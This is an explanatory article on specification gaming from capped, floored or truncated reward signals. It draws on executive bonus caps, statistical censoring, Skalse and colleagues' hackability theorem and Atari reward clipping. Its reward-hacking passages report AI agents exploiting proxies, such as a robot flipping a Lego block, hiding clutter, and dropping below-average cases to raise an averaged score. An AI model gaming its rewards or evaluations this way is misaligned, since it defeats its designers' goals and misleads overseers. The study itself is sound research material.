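# Specification gaming from truncated or censored reward signals

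## What a cutoff does to a reward signal

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the literal measure of success but fails to achieve what the measure's designer wanted. One cause is a cutoff, a point beyond which a scheme of pay, grading or training stops distinguishing outcomes or stops counting them. For example, a bonus may stop growing at a profit limit, a penalty may stop growing once the loss passes a certain size, an average may leave out unfinished cases, or a record may end after thirty days. Designers often have good reasons for cutoffs, such as limiting cost or protecting against freak results, but each cutoff changes which actions are rewarded.

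Suppose a manager receives a yearly bonus of 5% of the company's profit, counting only the first 10 million. Below that limit, the manager and the owners want roughly the same thing, because another million of profit brings the owners a million and the manager 50,000. Above it, the bonus stays at 500,000. If profit has already reached 12 million in November, the last 2 million bring the manager nothing. But the manager could add 100,000 to next year's bonus just by holding back some invoices for a few weeks so that those 2 million are booked in January, provided that next year's profit stays under the limit. The owners gain nothing from the delay and may lose by it. The accounting scholar Paul Healy looked for this kind of behaviour in real company accounts.

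### Agents, policies and proxies

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error. An agent is whatever chooses the actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is learning to put away a mug. The robot earns a positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy to raise the expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. A policy that brings a bonus of 500,000 six times in ten, and otherwise nothing, has an expected reward of 300,000. The manager, a hospital and a police force also count as agents, although people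 and organisations also care about things that no scheme rewards.

Designers can rarely reward the outcome they want, so they reward a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it. The owners of the company want a business that earns well for decades, but they pay for this year's profit up to 10 million. Someone who wants a tidy house might reward a robot for reducing the clutter in view. Dharna and colleagues point out that the robot could then hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

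*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known experiment in which the designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm earned the reward by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Similarly, a cap on the reward must be harmless until an agent is capable enough to reach it.

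Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most of them new and first-hand, from work by more than 100 researchers. They argue that the problem persists with large pretrained models. Because they chose the cases for being surprising, the collection shows that gaming still happens but not how often.

Gaming that comes from a cutoff is easier to study than the Lego case because anyone who reads the contract can see where the trouble will start. The height of a bottom face was a poor guide to stacking from the start, whereas profit may be a decent guide to what the owners want up to 10 million, the point at which the bonus stops following it.

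### Censored and truncated signals

A scheme censors a reward signal when it records outcomes past the cutoff at a fixed value, and truncates the signal when it drops those outcomes and averages the rest. If a censoring scheme has a cap c, it credits an outcome x as min(x, c), the smaller of the two. If it has a floor f, it credits max(x, f), the larger of the two.

Statisticians developed the distinction between censoring and truncation without incentives in mind. *Models of Truncation, Sample Selection, and Limited Dependent Variables* (Biørn and Wangen, 2011) traces the early work to Fisher, Bliss and Hald in the first half of the twentieth century, and credits James Tobin with bringing censoring, together with explanatory variables, into economics. In *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables* (*Econometrica* 26(1), January 1958), Tobin used data on 735 nonfarm American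 households to explain how much they spent on durable goods. *Tobit Models* (Amemiya, 1982) explains that spending could not fall below zero and some households had spent nothing, so observations piled up at zero and a straight line fitted through the data had the wrong slope. Tobin's solution was to assume an underlying quantity y* that could be negative. The recorded figure y is max(y*, 0), which equals y* when y* is positive and zero otherwise. If the survey had held no record of the households that bought nothing, the model would have been a truncated one.

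The Stata blog post *Understanding truncation and censoring* (2016) illustrates truncation with the heights of Royal Marines. The corps had a minimum height, so its records omit shorter men, and the average recorded height overstates the average height of British men. Greene's *Limited Dependent Variables* illustrates both truncation and censoring with two hypothetical studies of incomes. The first omits everyone below the poverty line, which is truncation, and the second reports all such people as earning exactly the poverty line, which is censoring. Authors use the terms differently. The textbook chapter *Censored and truncated models* calls the variable truncated in both cases and applies the distinction only to the sample. In its example, a survey of all households, including those that took no holiday, gives a censored sample of holiday spending, while a survey held in an airport gives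 a truncated one.

Ten invented outcomes are enough to show the difference: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 16 and 25.

| Treatment | What the record holds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 16, 25 | 9.5 |
| Cap at 10 (censored) | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 7.2 |
| Outcomes above 10 left out (truncated) | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6.0 |
| Floor at 5 (censored) | 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 16, 25 | 9.8 |
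| Outcomes below 5 left out (truncated) | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 16, 25 | 11.0 |

Truncation moves the average further than censoring at the same point, because a censored outcome still counts toward the average at the cutoff value. The directions agree with the general result in Greene's chapter that truncation from below raises the mean and truncation from above lowers it. Changes past the cutoff also have no effect on the average. If the 25 became 250, the capped average would still be 7.2, and if the 3 became −300, the average with a floor would still be 9.8.

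Statisticians can often correct some of the distortion a cutoff causes. Greene takes a 1987 newspaper report that the typical "upper affluent American" household made 142,000 dollars a year. The survey behind it covered only households making at least 100,000 dollars, which were 2% of the total. By assuming that incomes follow a lognormal curve, a common skewed distribution, he estimates an average of 25,554 dollars for all households, close to the official figure of about 25,000. The correction works because the cutoff did not change anybody's income, since households had no reason to earn more just to enter the survey. If the survey paid people according to what it recorded, their incomes would start to change, and the statistician could no longer assume the shape of the curve.

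### What an outcome past the cutoff is worth

Every scheme, either by a written rule or as a by-product of its arithmetic, gives an outcome past its cutoff some credit, which we can call the assigned value, a. Suppose that an outcome would earn r inside the cutoff and that moving it across the cutoff takes k in effort or risk. The agent gains by moving the outcome past the cutoff when a − r is greater than k, and by bringing an outcome back inside when r − a is greater than k. These conditions come from arithmetic, not from any study, and only evidence can show whether managers, hospitals or trained models pursue the gains.

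The assigned value is harder to work out. A capped outcome counts as the cap. If failed cases score zero, an agent that expects −5 from a case does better to let it fail, while an agent that expects 2 does worse. A case dropped from an average has no stated value, but we can derive one. Let n cases have the average m, and let x be the score of one of them. Without x, the average of the others is (nm − x)/(n − 1), which differs from m by (m − x)/(n − 1). This difference is positive exactly when x is below m, so dropping any below-average case raises the score, even if that case turned out well. The dropped case counts as the average of the others, because the agent would have received the same score if the case had stayed in and earned that average.

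In the list of ten, dropping the 3 raises the average from 9.5 to 10.2, while scoring that case as zero lowers it to 9.2. Biørn and Wangen complain that careless data handling sometimes blurs the difference between a zero and a missing value, which they call "of the utmost importance". For someone paid according to the average, treating that one case in ten as missing instead of zero raises the average by a full point.

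The assigned value of a dropped case also rises as the agent drops more cases. Once the 3, 4, 5 and 6 have gone, the remaining six outcomes average 12.8, so the 12, which began above average, is now worth dropping. An agent free to continue would end with only the 25, and a score of 25. This does not happen when a scheme adds up its cases instead of averaging them, because a missing case contributes zero to a sum and only negative cases are worth dropping. Developers of language models who mask over-length answers, leaving them out of a training update, likewise have to work out what a missing answer is worth.

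The assigned value doesn't have to equal the cutoff either. *Censored and truncated models* mentions a Dutch survey of food spending that withheld the figures of the top 5% of households, those above 13,030 guilders, and recorded an average value of 17,670 in their place. Nobody gained from this in a survey, but if a scheme paid people according to the recorded figure, a rise from 13,000 to 13,031 would be worth as much as a rise of 4,670 below the cutoff, and a great many people would probably end up just above it.

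A cutoff has a more gradual effect when the agent is uncertain about the outcome than when it knows the outcome in advance, as assumed so far. *Censored and truncated models* shows that, for a normally distributed outcome with a floor at zero, the slope of the expected recorded value equals the slope of the underlying quantity multiplied by the probability that the outcome ends up above the floor. By symmetry, the share of the ordinary incentive that remains under a cap equals the probability that the outcome ends up below the cap. If the manager's forecast of profit has a standard deviation of 2 million, 84% of the incentive to earn more remains at an expected profit of 8 million, half at 10 million, 16% at 12 million, and about 2% at 14 million. A bonus cap therefore weakens effort well before the company reaches the limit, but some effort remains even when expected profit is above it.

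### Four responses to a cutoff

One can predict four responses from the assigned-value rule: being indifferent to what happens past the cutoff, pushing outcomes past it, pulling outcomes back inside it, and gambling where the scheme cuts off losses.

Every outcome past a cutoff earns the same reward. If the cutoff is 10, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer a 25 to an 11. If penalties are capped, it gives the agent no reason to prefer a small disaster to a large one. The agent doesn't need to be cunning to become indifferent in this way, and if better outcomes take more effort, it stops at the cutoff. In machine learning, the training procedure adjusts the policy by comparing rewards, so equal rewards give it no basis for favoring the better outcome. Whether this does any harm depends on whether the designer cares about differences past the cutoff. For example, a buyer who needs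 only ten crates loses nothing when the supplier stops at ten.

An agent pushes outcomes past the cutoff when the value assigned there is higher than what they would earn inside it. Dropping the 3 from the list is the clearest example. A floor creates a weaker incentive. With a floor of 5, letting an outcome slip from 5 to 3 leaves the reward unchanged but saves effort, which may be enough reason for a busy agent to let it slip.

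The manager with the January invoices does the opposite and moves outcomes back into the range where they earn a reward. The surplus 2 million earned nothing above the cap, so the manager moved it to a year when it would count. A deadline can have the same effect. If late work earns zero and poor work earns something, the agent hands in poor work just before the deadline, even when another day would have made it good.

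A floor on reward encourages gambling because it limits how much losses count. Imagine a trader who keeps a share of gains and bears no part of losses. One position brings a certain gain of 1 million. Another has even odds of gaining 10 million or losing 12 million, and so loses 1 million on average. With losses counted as zero, the second position averages a gain of 5 million, so the trader's expected share is larger than from the safe position. Mathematically, a floor f replaces each outcome x with max(x, f). This function is convex, and the expected value of a convex function never falls, and usually rises, as outcomes spread out around the same average. A cap is concave and has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain 9 and an even chance of 0 or 20. The gamble is better on average, 10 against 9, but a cap of 10 reduces its expected credit to 5, so the agent turns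 down a risk that the designer would have wanted it to take.

### When a simplified reward is safe to optimise

Designers usually know that their measure is simpler than what they want, and hope that it is close enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that hope has a basis in reinforcement learning. Write J(π) for the expected total reward that policy π collects, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than early ones. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

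J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that expected true reward never falls when expected proxy reward rises. Ties in expected reward don't make a proxy hackable under this definition, so a useless proxy that gives the same reward for everything the agent does is still unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that credits the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that credits only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. Merging similar outcomes can also make a proxy hackable, depending on their true values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that credits 1 for each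 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and the bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen at 1, though their true values are 2.5 and 3.

A cap of 1 per room would also give a credit of 1 for every room, so the example applies directly to censored signals. For single, certain outcomes, a cap can create ties but never reverses an order, because if x is less than y, then min(x, c) is at most min(y, c). Reversals become possible when outcomes are added together, as with the rooms, or when they depend on chance. Skalse and colleagues show the effect of chance using an agent that moves along a line, where the true reward follows a bell curve and the proxy replaces the curve with flat steps. From a certain position, moving left or right with equal probability has a higher true value than staying put but a lower proxy value.

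If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, then an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem also exempts rewards with identical rankings. The argument is short when the agent can toss a coin at the start and then follow one policy throughout. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and mix them in varying proportions. Any other policy π matches some mixture in true reward and some mixture in proxy reward. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other, which is hacking. If they never differ, the two rewards rank all policies alike. A proxy that merges some outcomes and keeps others apart is therefore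 hackable, unless the merged outcomes make no difference to the ranking.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. This includes a cap on the reward at each step, but it includes a cap on a yearly total only if the state contains the running total. The theorem does not cover an average over the surviving cases, because that average is a ratio of two sums. However, the algebra of dropped cases already shows that such an average can rise while nothing improves.

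Allowing all random policies is a strong assumption, and Skalse and colleagues examine how much the theorem depends on it. The theorem still holds if the agent is restricted to policies close to the best, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in the same state, because each of these sets still contains a continuous range of mixtures. It fails for any finite list in which at least two policies behave differently. For such a list, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, though it may well not be the designer's own proxy. The smallest example in the paper has two states and two actions, which gives four deterministic policies. Only 12 of the 24 rankings of these four can come from a reward function, and in each of the 12 only two policies can tie without making the reward constant.

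The definition is also strict in another way, which Skalse and colleagues call arguably too strict. One pair of misranked policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely an agent is to find them. A robot that solved climate change but neglected the dishes would count as a violation for a dishwashing reward, even though such a robot is not a practical concern. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". But the danger is more than theoretical. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

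How much the theorem matters for a given scheme therefore depends on what the agent can do. If the manager can only decide how hard to work in a single year, and more work reliably brings more profit, a worse year never earns a larger bonus than a better one, though all years above 10 million earn the same bonus. Now suppose the manager can also choose when to date invoices. Honest booking gives profits of 12 million this year and 8 million next year. Delaying 2 million of invoices until next year annoys a customer and costs the company 100,000, so the profits become 10 million and 9.9 million. The company's total falls from 20 million to 19.9 million, but the profit that counts for the bonus rises from 18 million to 19.9 million, and the manager's two bonuses together rise from 900,000 to 995,000.

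## Bonuses and game scores with an upper limit

The manager who held back invoices until January is imaginary, but contracts like his are common. *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984; printed in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, 1985) cites a survey in which 90% of the thousand largest US manufacturing companies paid bonuses based on accounting profit in 1980. The median bonus in the survey's sample was 52% of base salary in 1978. Healy read the contracts and noticed that they set a lower limit on the profit that counts, and sometimes an upper limit too, so in some years a manager would do better by making profit look smaller. Earlier studies, whose results conflicted, had assumed that such a bonus always gives managers a reason to make profit look larger.

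### Healy's model of executive bonuses

In the model, the manager's bonus B is

B = p × min(U′, max(E − L, 0)),

where E is the reported profit, L is the lower limit, p is the manager's share, and U′ is the largest amount of profit above L that counts. The upper limit on profit itself is therefore U = L + U′. Real contracts tied these numbers to the company's accounts. Gulf Oil's 1980 plan set aside 6% of the profit above 6% of the company's capital, but never more than 10% of the dividends it paid. Managers who had reached that cap could raise it by paying larger dividends, which Healy thought might be useful, because managers otherwise tend to keep too much of the profit inside the company.

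Reported profit is the cash that the business brings in, plus or minus accruals, which are accounting adjustments for things like unpaid bills, unsold stock and the wear of machines. Accounting standards determine some accruals, but the manager controls others through choices such as which depreciation method to use or whether to speed up or delay deliveries at the end of the year. Healy assumed that these choices can move a year's profit by at most K in either direction. He also assumed that they cancel out over the manager's time with the company, so any profit the manager adds this year must be subtracted later.

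Suppose the limits are 100 and 150 million, K is 10 million, and the manager's share is 5%. The manager sees this year's profit before choosing the adjustment and has one more year to go.

| Profit before adjustment | Reported profit | Bonus without adjustment | Bonus with adjustment | Effect on next year's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 155 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +10 |
| 155 | 150 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +5 |
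| 145 | 150 | 2.25 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 120 | 130 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −10 |
| 85 | 75 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

When profit is 165 million, the last 15 million add nothing to the manager's bonus this year, so the manager defers as much as the rules allow. At 155 million, the manager defers only 5 million, because deferring more would reduce a certain bonus now in return for an uncertain one later. The manager also borrows from next year when profit is 145 or 120 million, again preferring a certain bonus now. At 145 million, the manager borrows only 5 million, because any more would exceed the upper limit and reduce next year's profit.

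If profit is 85 million, even the largest upward adjustment would raise it only to 95 million, below the lower limit. The bonus is zero whatever the manager reports, so the manager reports 75 million and saves 10 million for next year. Accountants call this "taking a bath".

When profit is between 90 and 110 million, the manager has a choice. With a profit of 95, he or she can report 105, collect a bonus on 5 million and start next year 10 million down, or report 85, collect nothing and start next year 10 million up. Suppose a million of next year's profit is worth w times as much to the manager as a million that counts toward this year's bonus. Reporting 105 is better only if 5 is more than 20w, so w must be below a quarter. In general, the manager does better to report the lower figure whenever profit is below 90 + 20w. Healy calls this threshold L′ and notes that it can be above or below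 the lower limit in the contract. If w is 0.9 the threshold is 108, and if w is 0.4 it is 98. Managers who expect a good but not spectacular next year therefore have the strongest reason to lower this year's reported profit.

Both limits censor profit, and the manager responds by reporting less of it in two cases. If profit is above the upper limit, the manager lowers the reported figure to bring it back within the limit, and if profit is too low to reach the lower limit, the manager reports an even lower figure. Healy assumes that neither adjustment affects how the company runs its business, so the owners are misinformed but don't lose money.

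### The evidence from company accounts

Healy began with the 250 largest US industrial companies in *Fortune*'s 1980 directory. He could not find bonus contract details for 123 of them, and he dropped others that paid no bonus or that tied the cap to salaries they did not disclose. This left 94 companies and 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. Thirty of the companies had plans with both an upper and a lower limit, and an upper limit applied in 447 of the company-years.

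Outsiders can't see which accruals a manager chose freely, so Healy used total accruals and compared years below the lower limit, above the upper limit, and in between. In plans with both limits, negative accruals, which reduce reported profit, were more common in years outside the limits than in years between them, and average accruals were lower. By his tests, chance would produce differences that large less than once in 200 tries. He adds in a footnote that this overstates the certainty, since a company's accruals in one year resemble those of the year before.

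Plans without an upper limit gave a weaker result. Accruals were negative in 62% of the years below the lower limit and 64% of the other years, a small difference in the opposite direction from Healy's prediction. Both figures are high because depreciation counts as a negative accrual. The average accrual was lower in years below the limit, as Healy predicted, at −3.7% of the company's assets compared with −1.6% in other years.

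The pattern was clearer for inventory. Across all the plans, the inventory part of accruals was negative in 41% of the years below the lower limit, 20% of the years between the limits and 31% of the years above the upper limit. For customers' unpaid bills, negative accruals were no more frequent above the upper limit than between the limits, although the average accrual was lower.

Healy himself explains a weakness in these comparisons. He counted a year as above the cap when cash flow exceeded the upper limit, but profit is cash flow plus accruals, so a year with unusually high cash flow tends to have low accruals even if nobody has manipulated anything. For example, if a company has a profit of 140 million and its customers pay 20 million of bills early, its cash flow is 160 million and its accruals are −20 million. With a cap at 150 million, it looks like a company whose manager is hiding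 profit. A similar bias affects the lower limit, where Healy sorted years by reported profit. If accounting rules force a company to write off 10 million and this pushes its profit below the limit, it enters the bottom group with negative accruals that its manager did not choose.

Healy had good evidence that the cap itself affected accruals. He divided the years in which profit was above the cap into ten groups by cash flow, and compared each group with years of similar cash flow at companies that had no cap. Early payment by customers would lower accruals at both kinds of company, but the companies above their cap had lower accruals in nine of the ten comparisons. If caps made no difference, nine or more comparisons would show this about 1% of the time. He then made the same comparisons for years in which profit was below the cap. If managers only move profit between years, companies with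 caps should report more profit than the others in those years, and they did in nine of ten comparisons.

Healy also looked at 342 changes of accounting method, such as a new way of calculating depreciation. Contrary to the theory, managers did not favour changes that reduced profit when profit was outside the bonus plan's limits. He suggests that changing methods is poorly suited to this purpose because companies rarely change back a year later. In nine of the twelve years he could compare, managers changed methods more often after their company had adopted or modified a bonus plan.

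A decade later, Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings*, used confidential data on the bonus plans of individual executives, whereas Healy had worked from the limits on a company's whole bonus pool. Like Healy, they found evidence that managers lower reported profit when their bonuses are at the maximum. They found no such effect below the minimum, and attributed Healy's result there to his method. Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995), in *Additional evidence on bonus plans and income management*, found smoothing at the lower limit, meaning that managers raised reported profit in bad years instead of lowering it further. Healy had named smoothing as the rival to his theory, which predicts the opposite for a bad year.

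In a very good year, however, smoothing and the bonus theory both predict that managers will hold profit back, so a manager who likes steady figures would look the same as one avoiding a cap. The comparison with uncapped companies helps separate the two explanations, because a preference for steady figures should be as common among their managers. It still depends on the two kinds of company being otherwise alike. Healy had only what he calls weak evidence of this, which was that they did not differ on average in debt, size or market risk.

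Deferral above a cap is therefore fairly well supported, but bath-taking below the lower limit is not. A plausible reason is that managers have more at stake than the bonus. They can trim a record profit and still report an excellent year, but if they make a bad year look worse, they may alarm lenders or lose their jobs. A few million of extra profit next year may not be worth that risk.

### Why companies keep caps

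Most companies kept bonus caps rather than paying managers the same share of every million in profit, even though caps may lead managers to hide profit. Bonham (2019), in *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation*, cites a finding by the pay researcher Kevin Murphy that 70% of the bonus plans in his sample had a minimum, a range in which the bonus grew, and a cap. Murphy also argued that managers may stop working once they reach the maximum, particularly if they cannot carry the surplus into another year. A company that stops its managers from deferring profit might therefore lose that profit altogether.

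Bonham offers two explanations, both based on errors in how accounts measure a company's success. His model lets the manager choose the probability of every possible outcome directly, which gives the manager about as much room as imaginable to exploit the shape of the contract. Even then, the best contract can be one that flattens out at both ends.

The first explanation applies when accounts tend to record gains and losses that later turn out not to be real. Bonham's example is a company that holds bonds and reports every change in their market price as profit or loss. Suppose the business itself earns 8 million, and bond prices add or subtract another 10 million by luck. A manager who receives 5% of any profit gets either 900,000 or nothing. If the company caps the bonus at 500,000, it saves 200,000 on average and can add that amount to the manager's salary. The manager then receives either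 700,000 or 200,000. The average is the same as before but the risk is smaller, so a cautious manager will accept lower pay. The cap also removes the manager's incentive to produce real gains above it, but Bonham shows that this loss can be worth accepting.

The second explanation applies when accounts tend to miss real gains. For example, a company usually can't report the expected profit from a valuable new product it hasn't sold yet. If larger gains are more likely to appear in the accounts, the manager has a reason to keep improving the result even though the bonus is capped. Suppose a true gain of 12 million has a 60% chance of appearing in this year's profit, a gain of 16 million has an 80% chance, and either one, if it appears, earns the maximum bonus of 500,000. The expected bonus is then 300,000 for the smaller gain and 400,000 for the larger one.

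Both explanations are theoretical, and Bonham proposes ways to test them against stock-market data. For example, if caps exist because reported profits are exaggerated, share prices should respond less and less to each extra million of reported profit at companies where managers' pay flattens out as profit rises. The model covers a single period, so its manager cannot defer profit to a later year, and Bonham says he does not deal directly with the manipulation of reports. He explains why a company might accept some lost effort above a cap, but the deferral that Healy found would be an additional drawback.

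### Reward clipping in Atari games

Programmers of learning agents had a different reason for capping rewards. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. DQN used a neural network to estimate each action's value, the total reward the agent could expect after taking it. After each step, it compared the estimate with a target, which was the reward it had just received plus the estimated value of its next position, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference.

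Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same settings for every game, but the games award points on very different scales. In Pong no reward is larger than 1, while in Ms. Pac-Man a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that when the targets double, the adjustments to the lower layers of the network quadruple, so a game with targets a thousand times larger produces adjustments a million times larger. A step size that suits one game is therefore far too small or too large for another, and adjustments that are too large can ruin what the network has already learned.

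DQN clipped every reward r to the range from −1 to 1, so the agent received max(−1, min(r, 1)). It also clipped the difference between estimate and target to the same range. Clipping the rewards did not affect Pong. In most games, however, nearly every reward is outside the range, so every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the agent then maximises how often it receives rewards rather than their sum. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trained agent gave ghosts no more weight than pellets worth 25 points each.

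Clipping limits each reward but not the total. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent might eat forty pellets for 1,000 points or a single ghost for 1,600. If each reward is clipped to 1, the pellets are worth 40 and the ghost is worth 1, so the agent prefers the lower-scoring result by a wide margin. If the programmers had instead capped the total at 1,000 points, the two results would have tied. An agent with a capped total becomes indifferent once it reaches the cap, which some safety researchers consider an advantage. An agent with clipped rewards always has a reason to continue, but it may spend its time on the wrong things. The cleaning robot of Skalse and colleagues made the same mistake when it preferred two low-value rooms to one high-value kitchen.

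A yearly bonus cap limits the total within one year, but over a career it works like clipping, because each year's bonus has its own limit. The manager can therefore gain by deferring profit, for example by splitting 155 million into 150 million this year and 5 million next year, so that both parts count towards a bonus. An Atari agent can't split the points for a ghost in this way, so it turns to the pellets, which already give points in small amounts.

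### Learning without clipping

van Hasselt and colleagues set out to remove the clipping without making the network unstable again. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running estimate of the average μ of the targets and of their spread σ, and trains the network to predict (Y − μ)/σ instead of the raw target Y. Every target moves and shrinks by the same rule, so a ghost remains 64 times as valuable as a pellet.

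The values of μ and σ keep changing as the agent improves, and each change would alter all of the network's estimates at once. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the network's last layer each time to compensate. Suppose μ is 5, σ is 10, and the network outputs 2 for some action, which stands for a value of 10 × 2 + 5 = 25. If a large reward then moves μ to 15 and σ to 50, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that the output becomes 0.2, which still stands for 50 × 0.2 + 15 = 25.

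Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art in a small experiment. They trained networks to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 and output their values, but included the number 65,535 once every thousand examples. An ordinary network did best with a step size one-tenth of the best one for Pop-Art, because larger steps made the rare large number too disruptive. With such small steps, it learned almost nothing from the examples in between.

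They then trained three versions of an improved DQN on 57 Atari games: one with clipping, one without it, and one with Pop-Art in place of clipping. They measured the typical size of the network's adjustments in each game. Without clipping, this size differed between games by a factor of more than a million, even leaving out the most extreme games. The factor was almost ten thousand with clipping and less than a hundred with Pop-Art. After 200 million frames of training per game, they compared the real scores of the clipped and Pop-Art agents over 100 rounds of up to half an hour. They scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and a human player was 100%.

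The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4%, but the average was 34%, so a few very large improvements account for most of the gain. The Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. Results in Centipede and Gopher improved greatly, and in Frostbite the agent went from less than half of human performance to nearly human level.

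In the other 25 games the clipped agent did better, although clipping had hidden the real size of the rewards during training. Scores in Video Pinball and Star Gunner were much lower without clipping. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at everything else that moved, and this safer approach earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that both agents gave too little weight to later rewards. Each step into the future reduced a reward's weight by 1%, so the agents took account only of the next dozen seconds or so. A large reward nearby could then lead the agent into a position that was worse for the rest of the game, and clipping happened to weaken this effect by making the reward smaller.

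The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipped rewards, since the Pop-Art agent also didn't use the clipped differences and had better-scaled adjustments. Any of these three changes could explain a better score in Centipede. The agent's changed behaviour towards the ghosts is stronger evidence, because it is what we would expect from the change in reward.

Later programs kept the idea of shrinking large numbers but avoided the flat part. In 2018 Tobias Pohlen and colleagues at DeepMind trained an Atari agent on targets that they had compressed with the function

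h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

where ε is a small positive number. R2D2 and MuZero, two later DeepMind agents, used nearly the same function. Leaving out the small last term, a target of 25 becomes 4.1 and a target of 1,600 becomes 39, so the larger one counts about ten times as much instead of 64 times. Because the curve always rises, two different targets never become equal, and because it applies to the target and not to each reward, forty pellets no longer beat a ghost. If the outcome of every action is certain, the agent ranks its actions exactly as it would without compression.

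Compression, like a cap, can lead an agent to reject a gamble with a higher average score, though the effect is milder. An even chance of 1,600 points or nothing averages 800 points, but its average compressed value is 19.5. A certain 600 points has a compressed value of 23.5, so the agent takes the 600.

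## Losses and wrong answers that cost nothing extra

A trader who shares in gains but not in losses may prefer a gamble that loses money on average, even when the odds are quite poor. Suppose an investment firm pays a trader 10% of any gain and charges nothing for a loss. A safe project gains 20 million. A gamble gains 100 million or loses 150 million at even odds. The trader expects 2 million from the safe project and 5 million from the gamble. The firm expects to lose 25 million on the gamble before paying any bonus.

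Let p be the chance that the gamble succeeds. The trader prefers the gamble when 100p > 20, which means p > 0.2. Ignoring the bonus, the firm prefers it only when 100p − 150(1 − p) > 20, which means p > 0.68. When p is between 0.2 and 0.68, the trader takes a gamble that the firm would refuse. The trader's condition doesn't include the 150 million loss, so the gamble would be just as attractive to the trader if the possible loss were a billion.

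Less extreme risks have the same effect, because max(x, 0) is convex. If profit is normally distributed around zero, the average of max(x, 0) is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. A business that breaks even on average, with a standard deviation of 50 million, is therefore worth as much to the trader as the safe gain of 20 million, and doubling the standard deviation doubles the expected bonus. Firms can restrain traders by limiting value-at-risk (the loss exceeded only with a stated small probability) or by using contracts that make them share losses.

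### Limited liability

Company law creates a similar floor. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but owe nothing more if the company fails. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the resulting conflict with lenders in 1976. Suppose a company owes a bank 100 million and can choose between a certain 120 million and an even chance of 180 million or 40 million. The gamble yields 110 million on average, 10 million less than the safe choice. But shareholders keep only what remains after the debt is paid, so they expect 40 million from the gamble and 20 million from the safe choice. The bank expects only 70 million from the gamble, instead of the full 100 million. Jensen and Meckling argued that lenders foresee this and charge for it, so the owners eventually bear much of the cost.

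Debt also has an advantage. *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) models an investor and an entrepreneur who both have limited liability and are risk-neutral. If the investor's receipts must never fall when profit rises, debt is the contract that best encourages effort, because the entrepreneur keeps all the profit above the repayment. A shareholder with half the company would keep only half of any extra profit. Without that condition on receipts, the best contract gives the entrepreneur all the profit if it exceeds some level and nothing if it doesn't. The entrepreneur in this model chooses how hard to work but not how risky the business is. If the entrepreneur could choose both, debt would also encourage risk-taking.

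Limited liability may not make every manager gamble more. Malcomson (2010), in *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?*, agrees that individuals who don't mind risk take more of it when their own losses are limited, but finds that managers under contract may not if they must do costly research before they decide. An owner who cannot punish bad work has to pay more for the outcomes that good work makes more likely. If careful research mainly helps a manager avoid disasters, the owner will pay well for avoiding them, and the manager may become more cautious. The floor in the trader's contract is harmful partly because the firm pays the same 10% for every gain, however the trader made it.

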